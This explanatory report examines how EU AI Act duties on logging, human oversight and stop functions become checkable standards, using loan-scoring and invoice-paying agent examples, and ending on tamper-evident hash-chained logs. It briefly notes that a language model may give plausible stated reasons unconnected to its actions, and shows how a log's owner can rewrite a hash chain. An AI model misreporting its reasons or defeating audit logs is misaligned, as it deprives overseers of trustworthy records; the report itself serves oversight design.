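# Auditability and stoppability requirements in national AI safety standards

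## How a safety goal becomes a requirement that can be checked

Laws on artificial intelligence commonly require that people be able to inspect an AI system, correct it and switch it off. Technical standards turn these demands into testable requirements by specifying what the system must record, which functions its operator must have and what must happen when someone presses stop. Auditability means that someone other than the system's maker can establish afterwards what it did and whether that met the rules. Adjustability means that an authorised person can override, reverse, limit or change the system's behaviour while it is in use. Stoppability means that an authorised person can halt the system in time and leave it in a safe state, one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control.

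Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve or refuse loans, and an applicant complains three months after being refused. If the system is auditable, the financial supervisor can find out which data it used, which version of the model was running and what led to the refusal. If it is adjustable, a loan officer can overturn the refusal, and a manager can bar the system from approving any loan above €20,000 without a second review. If the bank discovers that the system has been treating monthly incomes as yearly ones, stoppability means that someone can halt it before the next batch of letters goes out, and that open applications are held for a human to decide, not lost or left half decided.

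An assessor can't check a goal such as "humans can halt the system" without knowing which humans, how fast, and what counts as halted. The European Union has the most formal process for turning such a goal into a requirement that can be checked. It starts with a legal duty, followed by a standard, the maker's design, an assessment before sale, and supervision afterwards.

### One goal, from the law to the bank

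Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. In this example, the provider is a software company, and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

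Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt and requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", a phrase that a provider could interpret in its own favor.

Standards fill such gaps. Since 1985, EU product law has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the Commission has requested standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, record-keeping through logs, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The stop button falls under human oversight, which the draft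 standard prEN 18229-3 covers.

The European Commission's checklist for judging finished standards makes it fairly clear what "checkable" means. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. A standard should also avoid interpreting the law or unsuitably repeating it. A clause that read "the operator shall be able to stop the system" would fail because it unsuitably repeats the law, and probably also because it leaves room for arbitrary choices. The following wording, which is only an illustration and comes from no standard, might pass because an assessor can test it with a stopwatch: five seconds after an authorised person triggers the stop, the system issues no further credit decisions,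 and every open application appears in a queue for staff with its data intact.

The provider then has to build the stop button. Loan software is rarely a single program. One component may compute the score, another compare it with the bank's limits, and another send the letters. A button that halts only the scoring could let refusals keep going out. So the provider has to decide where to put the button and which components it stops, and record the design and test results in the technical documentation that the Act requires. Article 14 also lets the provider leave some measures to the deployer. For instance, the bank might decide which of its staff may press the button.

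Before a system is sold, it goes through conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether it meets the requirements set for it. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out this assessment itself, with no independent inspector. In this procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. An outside assessor, which EU law calls a notified body, assesses certain biometric systems, chiefly where the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. Notified bodies also assess AI inside products such as medical devices, where the law on those products already requires outside assessment.

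Self-assessment gives the standard a good deal of weight because of a legal effect called the presumption of conformity. If a provider builds its system to a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because public authorities have to disprove conformity. The presumption applies only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", in the words of the Commission's standardisation request, and a provider may ignore the standard and show compliance some other way. But it remains possible that nobody outside the software company tries the stop function before the bank starts using the system, and that an authority would then have to rebut the company's own test.

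After the sale, the provider must gather data on how the system performs and report serious incidents. The bank must monitor the system and suspend its use if it sees a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A market surveillance authority, which for a bank's loan system is normally the financial supervisor, can demand the documents, order corrections or take the system off the market. For many systems, the authority's review will be the first time an outsider examines the stop function, and it may well happen because something has gone wrong.

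### Who writes the standards

Experts negotiate a standard in a committee, and the standard binds nobody on its own. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop international AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. In Europe, the AI Act standards come from CEN, the European standards committee for general matters, and CENELEC, the one for electrotechnical matters. The two committees set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

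The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies from 34 countries, including Germany's DIN and, despite Brexit, Britain's BSI. Experts apply to join JTC 21 through one of these bodies. Once a European standard exists, each member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. The Commission sends observers. Its reply to the Ombudsman listed seven officials registered with JTC 21, who attend meetings and advise on the law but do not vote or draft.

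In China, National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) drafts national standards on cybersecurity, including the security of AI, and the state issues them as either mandatory or recommended. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, publishes the best-known texts. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. The framework gains force only where a law, contract or purchasing rule refers to it.

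European committees prefer to adopt an international standard where a suitable one exists, and standing agreements with ISO allow them to take one over in full. For quality management, an obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. The European Commission examined it and ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from those of the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk broadly, as an effect of uncertainty, and covers how an organisation handles it, whereas the Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. A bank could manage the risk of bad loans well under the ISO definition and still treat applicants unlawfully.

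### Standards for organisations and standards for products

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, procedures and reviews. A product standard covers what the organisation makes. An auditor working from a management standard can establish that the software company has a procedure for testing stop functions, that someone is responsible for it, and that the company kept the results. To establish whether the stop button on this particular system works, the auditor needs a product standard and a test.

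EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, is also a management standard, which the EU had written in place of the ISO text. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. The published standard has to be bought, so this description relies on the public sample of the October 2025 draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft's contents include verification and validation, product documentation, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents and handling of nonconformities. The introduction equates quality with compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers. One annex relates the standard to the other harmonised standards, and Annex ZA relates it to the requirements of the Act.

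The draft defines an audit as a "systematic and independent process" for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively. A note adds that an organisation may carry out an internal audit itself or have someone do it on its behalf, so a company can meet this definition without any outsider seeing its system. Auditability, as defined above, is stricter because it requires that someone other than the maker be able to establish what happened.

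A management standard can still help with stoppability, because software changes after sale. A stop function that worked in January can break with an update in May, and only an organisation with a working procedure for changes is likely to notice. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into practical processes open to verification, which is about right, since the standard covers the process. In the loan example, a bank that develops its own system can meet most of the quality management duty in Article 17 by following the internal governance rules of EU financial law.

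### From a draft to the Official Journal

A European standard for the AI Act begins with a request from the Commission, which issued its first in 2023, before the Act had passed, and an amended one in 2025. Working groups in JTC 21 then write a draft, which carries the prefix "prEN". The draft goes to public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment through the national members. After that the members hold a formal vote, CEN and CENELEC ratify the text, and it appears as an "EN".

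A published standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission first assesses the text against the law and its own request, and it adopts a decision citing the standard only if it is satisfied. The presumption of conformity applies from the day of citation. The European Parliament or a member state can still formally object that the standard falls short, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

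Work on the standards ran late. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts, and the European Commission reported problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures that the two bodies' technical boards adopted on 14–16 October 2025. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts and pass them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft would still go to public enquiry, but members would skip the formal vote if the result was positive. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

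CEN and CENELEC called the package exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations that have a recognised role in European standard-setting. But where the members skip the vote, JTC 21 does not deal with comments from the enquiry until the next version of the standard. If a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a clause on halting allows too long a delay, and the national members approve the draft anyway, the clause goes into the first edition unchanged. The Commission's review is then the last real check before the text takes legal effect.

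### The position in December 2026

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete the process from approval to citation as a harmonised standard. CEN's record shows that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. The tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July, and at the end of that month CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert identifies Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 as the legal instrument for the citation and gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard. The Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, reports that the Commission announced the publication on 19 October.

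The standards for logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), and cybersecurity, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), were still drafts when Slovenia's standards body issued them in July 2026. The standard with legal effect, EN 18286, therefore concerns how a provider runs its organisation. A software company that follows it fully gains no presumption that its stop button satisfies Article 14, and must still argue this from the text of the law.

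It has more time to do so than the original Act allowed. The high-risk duties were due to apply to systems like the bank's from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in its Official Journal to amend the Act. Parliament had settled its position on 16 June and the Council had decided on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

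Until then no provider of a loan system has to meet Article 14, so the missing standards do less damage than they would have under the old timetable. If the standards are delayed again, Article 41 allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications" instead. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use that power, but it was considering guidance to cover the gap. It would reconsider using the power if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

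### Who sits on the committee, and who may read its work

Private associations are thus writing texts that decide in practice what a legal duty requires. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, has objected to this since at least the start of 2025. It complained that JTC 21 publishes no minutes or list of participants, and that confidentiality rules bind the experts. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) replied that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and part of a code of conduct that participants are reminded of at the start of every meeting. That answer is weak because the same code, as the Commission's later reply to the Ombudsman shows, commits participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official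 minutes.

The group then asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of the working group that handles risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August 2025 that it held no such documents. After a complaint, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Ombudsman's opening letter quotes the Commission's earlier explanation for keeping the minutes private, "for both personal data protection and copyright reasons".

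In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how they are developed. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards that the public otherwise had to buy. The Court held that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose them, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

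The European Commission accepts that ruling but reads it narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also says that releasing those documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn part of their income from selling standards. On this reading, EN 18286 became part of EU law when it was cited in October 2026, and the Commission must now disclose it to people who ask. The ruling did not cover the logging draft in July because the draft had not yet been cited.

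Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, did not think this settled the matter. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She seems right about that. The Commission argued that the ruling creates no public interest in the preparatory papers, but such an interest could have other grounds, an obvious one being the standards' effect on fundamental rights.

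CEN and CENELEC defended themselves in an annex to the Commission's reply. Their internal regulations, which are public, say that working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. But they pointed to the public enquiry, which is open to all interested parties through the national members. They added that for AI they had gone beyond their usual practice, with a website for JTC 21, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. The enquiry is the strongest part of this defence, since it lets outsiders see a full text while it can still change. But it comes after the committee has made most of its choices, and the October 2025 procedure weakened it further by postponing the answers to comments.

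The other half of the complaint is that a few large technology companies dominate the committee. The Commission pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The figure is hard to interpret. It doesn't show who does the writing, the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission holds no official statistics of its own. The "independents" may also include consultants with industry clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants those clients disclosed.

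There is better evidence that other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. EU money supports these organisations. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants and the trade union confederation €366,000, though these sums cover all subjects, not just AI. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

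Corporate Europe Observatory proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which include declarations of interests and published membership. The Commission objected that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems and much of the technical knowledge. That is a fair objection to barring people with an interest, but it does not apply to the more modest demand that they say whom they work for. The Commission's only answer to that demand was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), supported more openness and called on the Commission to act.

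## What an AI system must record

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The article is very short and leaves most of the details to a standard, including which events to record, in how much detail and in what format. JTC 21 sent out a draft of this logging standard for comment in May 2026. An event log is a record that the system itself makes of defined events and their times, so a spreadsheet in which a clerk types the day's loan refusals doesn't count.

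### The duties in the AI Act

*EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, sums up the three purposes of logs under Article 12 as risk detection, monitoring after sale and oversight in use. For risk detection, the log must capture events that help identify when the system may present a risk or may have undergone a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The bank's system might need to record applications whose stated income is far outside the usual range, since that could have exposed the confusion of monthly and yearly incomes. For monitoring after sale, the software company would want approval rates and error counts, and for oversight in use, the bank would want to know how often its staff overturned a refusal.

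The Act specifies what logs must contain for only one group of systems, those for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act requires input data only for matches, so the log need not include faces that the system wrongly failed to match. This protects passers-by, but it means that nobody can count missed matches from such a log.

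Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If an applicant complains nine months after a refusal, the company may already have deleted the log, unless it decided that a longer period was appropriate. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

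Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The bank holds the logs if it runs the loan software on its own servers, but the software company probably holds them if the software runs as a cloud service. If a third company hosts the underlying model and keeps the only record of the calls made to it, neither article clearly covers that record.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep what it has recorded, but none of them explicitly requires the deployer to leave logging switched on. That requirement has to come from the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect and store logs, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow them.

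The six-month minimum is probably the easiest of these duties to check. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. It checked retention by comparing the stated period with six months, and scored a perfect 1.00 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms. A method that searched for similar text scored 0.23. The test was small, with 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, and the program read companies' descriptions of their logs, not the logs themselves.

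The other logging gaps listed in the same paper take more judgement. They include logs that miss necessary events, logs that staff fill in by hand or only for a sample of cases, and entries that don't identify the version of the system. The paper also treats certain fields as mandatory, including the system's identity, the time, the input, the output and the operator's identity. These fields are sensible, but Article 12 lists none of them outside biometric identification.

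### What counts as an event

DIN (2026) sells the full English text of the draft, prEN 18229-1, from €90.50. The free sample of CEN's text contains the definitions and the first general requirements, but it breaks off partway through a table and gives only the headings of the later clauses.

The draft defines an event as a change of state of any type, or "a change of a particular set of circumstances". A note adds that an expected change which fails to occur is also an event. If the bank requires a second review of every loan above €20,000 and the review never takes place, the system could log the omission. This is useful because many failures are missed steps. But a definition this broad does not keep the log to a manageable size. The draft's examples include a new temperature reading, a rise in processor use, a fall in accuracy and a change in security status.

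Traceability generally means the ability to trace the system and its history. For Article 12, it has the narrower meaning of being able to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the automatic logs. The account must let a competent authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

This test is a fairly low bar for a system that makes decisions about people. If a bank used the approved version of the software, as intended, to score a loan application that was then refused, the log could pass without showing whether the refusal was correct. The test doesn't mention the applicant or the bank.

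### Matching the log to the hazard

The draft repeats the three purposes from Article 12 and adds a fourth, meeting the special requirements for remote biometric identification. The provider must then decide how much traceability suits the system's purpose, and compare the hazardous situations it has identified with a table of "traceability levels". The table pairs features of a hazard with extra requirements. Under its first row, if any of the possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it.

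For some systems that could mean far more than six months. An applicant who loses a house because of a wrongful refusal has arguably suffered irreversible harm, and unlawful bias in lending may become visible only after years of decisions. An assessor could check this requirement by comparing the retention setting with the time such harm takes to surface, although the check is weakened because the provider supplies that estimate.

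The provider also decides what counts as a hazard, within the draft's definition of harm. The draft defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those. A system that only loses its owner's money would have little to log under this table, unless someone argued that the loss interfered with the right to property.

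DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) sorts the events that a system must log into groups, according to its contents list. Two groups support the analysis of hazardous situations. The others cover signs of a substantial modification, monitoring after sale, and monitoring by deployers. Another clause covers "continual reassessment" of which events to log.

The draft needs that clause because the provider chooses which events to log based on hazards it already knows about, and a note in the same draft says the provider may have missed a risk before the sale. The introduction to the international draft on logging says more directly that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The first version of a log may therefore well lack the entry needed to explain the first serious incident. Logging everything is not a good solution, because it costs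 money, can slow the system down and fills the log with personal data.

The European draft has one clause on storage and retention and another on log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy. Logs need protection because they are weak evidence if their owner can edit them without being detected.

### Two standards for one duty

The international draft is ISO/IEC 24970, from the ISO and IEC subcommittee SC 42. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains the division of labour between it and the European standard through the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation, and the European standard adapts it to the AI Act, with an annex that links the standard's clauses to the Act's articles. The European standard cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some or all of the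 international text becomes a requirement for anyone who follows the European one.

The iTeh Standards sample of *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a November 2025 draft, describes a log entry as typically holding a time, a source, an event code, the data itself and sometimes a severity rating. It sorts the triggers for logging into three groups. The first group comes from operation and includes software errors, unusual inputs and user requests. The second comes from automated monitoring, which may detect an attack, unwanted bias or a gradual decline in the model's accuracy. The third comes from human oversight, for example when an operator overrides an output. The draft also counts entries that people write by hand, so its definition of a log is broader than the automatic records in Article 12.

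The standard does not prescribe a log format, though an annex gives an example data structure that companies may adapt or ignore. A financial supervisor comparing two lenders' logs might therefore have to learn two formats first. BSI's *AI system logging* proposes a further standard that would define log formats with machine-readable schemas for the Act's record-keeping duties.

ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft when Smith wrote about it in June 2026. The project record for the German version of CEN's text already lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but still labels the European edition "FprEN", the prefix for a final draft. The public enquiry on prEN 18229-1 opened on 28 May. ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), the Serbian standards body's record, lists 27 July as the date voting closes.

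Catalogue entries list publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the draft prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the draft European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. Both dates are well after the last quarter of 2026, when CEN-CENELEC had hoped to have the key standards ready. The duties for credit scoring begin on 2 December 2027, so providers would have about six months to prepare after the standards are published, and less time after the Commission cites them.

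### An agent pays an invoice

A manufacturer might pay its suppliers through an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software. Article 12 would not apply, because paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The firm would still want a log for its accounts and its auditor, and it could follow ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI systems of any kind.

On 3 March an invoice for €18,400 arrives by email in the name of a company that supplies pumps. The agent matches it to a purchase order and prepares a payment, a finance manager approves it, and the agent sends the instruction to the bank. In April the supplier complains that it has received nothing. A useful log would contain at least these records:

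| Record | Entry in this case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Approval at 14:02:11, payment at 14:02:15 | Did the approval come before the payment? |
| System version | Release of the agent, exact version of the model, version of its instructions | Was this the system that the firm had tested? |
| Input reference | Identifiers of the email, the invoice file and the purchase order | Which documents did the agent process? |
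| Tool called | The "create payment" function of the bank's interface | What kind of action did the agent take, and where? |
| Parameters | €18,400, payee's name, account number | What exactly did it instruct the bank to do? |
| Output | The bank's acceptance and a payment number | Did the payment go through? |
| Human approval | Manager's user ID, the decision, the details shown on the screen | Who authorised the payment, and on what information? |

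An investigator can start from the output, which shows that the bank accepted the payment. The account number in the parameters is not the one in the firm's supplier register. The input reference leads to the emailed invoice, which contains the same wrong number and turns out to be a forgery. Without that reference, the investigator could not have told whether the firm had been defrauded or the model had garbled the number.

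The approval record shows that the manager's screen displayed the supplier's name and the amount but no account number, so the manager had no chance of catching the fraud and was not at fault. If the log had recorded only "approved", the manager would have looked careless, and the firm might have left the screen as it was.

The email system, the agent, the approval screen and the bank's interface probably each keep a log, so the seven records also need a shared identifier that ties them to one payment. The draft from iTeh Standards requires links between entries only if the links are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A provider could therefore avoid building them by arguing that any one of these conditions is not met.

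Clocks are another weak point. The approval and the payment are four seconds apart, so if two machines' clocks differ by ten seconds, the log can't show which came first. The draft only recommends that entries carry a time, although VDE's summary of a later clause lists time stamps among the things logs must capture. If an entry has a time stamp, the draft requires its accuracy to be appropriate to the event, and the provider must justify that accuracy in the technical documentation. A provider would have trouble justifying a ten-second error for this agent.

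### When identical runs give different outputs

A language model often gives different answers to the same input, whereas a traditional credit-scoring formula returns the same score every time for the same applicant. The model usually picks each word at random from a weighted set of options, and small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations can change the result even when the operator turns the randomness off.

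The log must hold the output itself and anything the agent looked up to produce it, such as the supplier's entry in the register as it stood on 3 March. Keeping only the input and the version number would save storage, but it isn't enough, because running the system again may produce a different payment.

Driouich and colleagues count it as a gap if logs are not linked to version information in a way that enables reproducibility. If reproducibility means getting the identical output again, it is an unreasonable requirement for many language models. The European draft requires only a sufficient account of how the system was functioning, which stored outputs can provide.

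Repeated runs can still show how often an agent makes an error, which the log of a single payment can't. Suppose the firm gives the forged invoice to a test copy of the agent 1,000 times. If the agent uses the forged account number in 990 runs, it has a design fault, but if it does so in only three, it has a rare error that needs a different remedy.

### When the model changes behind the interface

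Many AI products send their requests to a model that another company runs. The product's log may record the model's name correctly, but that company can reassign the name to a newer model. The log would then show the same name in May and June even though the product had started to treat invoices differently. Such a log would fail the European draft's traceability test, because nobody could use it to verify that the system in operation matched the version placed on the market.

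A contract can solve part of this problem. Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. A loan software company could use this agreement to demand a fixed version of the model, or at least notice of any change and an exact version number with every reply. It would still have to trust the model company, since it can't inspect the model itself.

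The software could also check for changes on its own by scoring the same 200 invented loan applications every night and logging the results. A sudden shift in the scores suggests that someone has replaced the model. If the scores normally vary from night to night, a shift has to be larger than that variation to be noticed, so this method will catch a large change but may miss a small one that matters to a few applicants.

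A new model does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for such updates in its original assessment, or if the change affects neither compliance nor the system's purpose. If it does count, the Act requires a new conformity assessment, so it is important that the log shows the change. The European draft has a clause on events that indicate a potential substantial modification.

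### When the log holds personal data

The loan system's log contains incomes, debts and refusals, all tied to named people. An investigator would prefer to have all of these records for years, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them.

The conflict is mild for the first six months. An applicant can't normally force the bank to delete the log in that period, because the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data that the law obliges an organisation to keep. But Articles 19 and 26(6) set the six months only where other law, "in particular" data protection law, does not provide otherwise. They also don't authorise logging more than the purposes in Article 12 require.

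Keeping logs after that period is harder to justify. The traceability table calls for longer retention where harm is irreversible, but standards are voluntary, and following one is not in itself a legal obligation under the GDPR. A provider would have to argue that the Act already requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and that the standard shows what is appropriate. This argument seems reasonable, at least once the Commission has cited the standard, but a data protection authority might not accept it for every field in the log.

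Keeping different data for different periods makes more sense. The bank could keep full entries for as long as individual complaints are likely, then remove names, addresses and account numbers and keep the rest to look for bias that emerges slowly. ISO/IEC 24970 calls this a de-identification process, which breaks the link between identifying details and the person or organisation they describe. The bank could then no longer use those entries to answer a named applicant, and it would have to make sure that the remaining details, such as a postcode and an unusual occupation, don't still identify someone.

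Another common solution is to store a reference instead of the data, as with the invoice file above. This keeps the log small and the sensitive document in one protected place. But if the bank deletes the application file after a year and keeps the log for five, the reference points to a file that no longer exists. The two retention periods therefore have to match wherever the reference is needed as evidence.

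The international draft requires the technical documentation to "explain and justify" any privacy-related constraints. This stops a provider from omitting an inconvenient field and citing privacy only when someone asks for the missing data.

### Logs, documentation and explanations

Technical documentation describes how a system is supposed to work, while a log records what it did on particular occasions. The provider writes the documentation before the sale and, under Article 18, keeps it for ten years. An assessor needs both to make sense of either. For example, if the loan system's log shows no errors for a day, the system may have worked correctly, or the log's storage may have been full. The sample from iTeh Standards shows that the documentation must specify how the system handles logging failures, including an overloaded log memory, and justify the criteria for choosing which events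 to log.

Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation of many high-risk decisions that significantly affect them. The bank would have to tell the refused applicant what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. If the system uses a simple scoring formula, the bank can work this out from the log by applying the formula to the recorded inputs and seeing how many points the applicant lost on each.

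That does not work for an agent built on a language model, because the inputs and output don't show how the model got from one to the other. The log may include the model's stated reasons for the payment, and the international draft allows for notes of this kind that add "interpretive context". But those reasons are also output. The log can establish that the model produced them at 14:02 on 3 March, but not that they led to the payment, since a language model can give a plausible reason that had no part in what it did.

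## When a log counts as audit evidence

An auditor often doesn't need to know why a model acted as it did. If the manufacturer's rule is that a manager must approve every payment above €10,000, the auditor needs to know whether a manager approved this one, not how the agent came to trust a forged invoice. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability from two properties that people often confuse with it. Transparency means that information about a system is available, and explainability means that people can understand how it works. Both help an auditor, but a system can be auditable without much of either, as long as someone can assess it systematically and independently against set standards.

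It is tempting to go straight from "the system keeps logs" to "the system is auditable". That step relies on four premises:

1. Nobody has altered the log since the system wrote it.
2. The log is complete, at least for the events that bear on the question.
3. The auditor is independent.
4. The auditor can see enough to interpret the log.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record relevant events, which covers part of the second premise. It doesn't mention the other premises.

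### A hash chain on three entries

Whoever runs the server can usually edit an ordinary log without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, usually with a hash chain. A hash chain relies on a hash function, H, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same string, changing a single comma gives a different one, and in practice nobody can find other data that produce a given string.

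In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry at position i, h(i) is its hash, and h(0) is a fixed starting value that need not be secret. The log for the forged invoice of 3 March might have three entries. The hashes below are invented and have four characters, while real ones often have 64.

| i | Entry e(i) | Original hash h(i) | Hash recomputed after an edit to entry 2 |
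|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent prepares a payment of €18,400 | H(h(0), e(1)) = a3f1 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Manager approves at 14:02:11; screen shows name and amount | H(a3f1, e(2)) = 7c09 | 19d4 |
| 3 | Agent sends the payment at 14:02:15 | H(7c09, e(3)) = e52b | 60ae |

Suppose the company that supplied the agent also stores the log and wants to blame the manager. It edits the second entry to say that the screen also showed the account number. An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash gets 19d4, but the log still holds 7c09, which exposes the edit. If the company replaces 7c09 with 19d4, the third entry's hash, e52b, no longer matches because it depends on the old value.

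The company can then replace e52b with 60ae too. The three hashes are then consistent, and an auditor who has only the log can't tell it from an unaltered one. Recomputing the hashes is quick even for a very long log. A hash chain alone can therefore reveal a careless edit, but it gives little protection against the company that controls the log.

The solution is to give the latest hash to an outsider, such as the auditor or a timestamping service. If the outsider received e52b at 14:03 on 3 March, a log that now ends in 60ae must have changed since then. Each hash depends on everything before it, so the latest one protects all three entries, and the outsider can't read the payment details from it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) makes the same point about signed logs, that a valid chain doesn't rule out rewriting by its owner unless someone else holds a checkpoint.

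A company that lodges a hash of its log with an outside party once a month can still rewrite or delete anything it has logged since the last hash. For an agent that makes payments, an hourly hash would be more sensible. An assessor could easily check how often the company lodges hashes, because the outside party's receipts show when each one arrived.

Hash chains also complicate the deletion of personal data. If the bank removes applicants' names from old entries, the chain no longer verifies. To avoid this, the bank can store each name and a random number outside the log, and put only a hash of the two combined in the log. It can later delete the name and number without breaking the chain.

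### Events that never reach the log

If the agent also made a second payment to the forger and the logging software never recorded it, the three-entry chain would still verify, because nothing in it depends on the missing event. Lodging the latest hash with the outsider wouldn't reveal the omission, because the log would already be incomplete. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal it either, because the software would number them 1, 2 and 3 with no gap.

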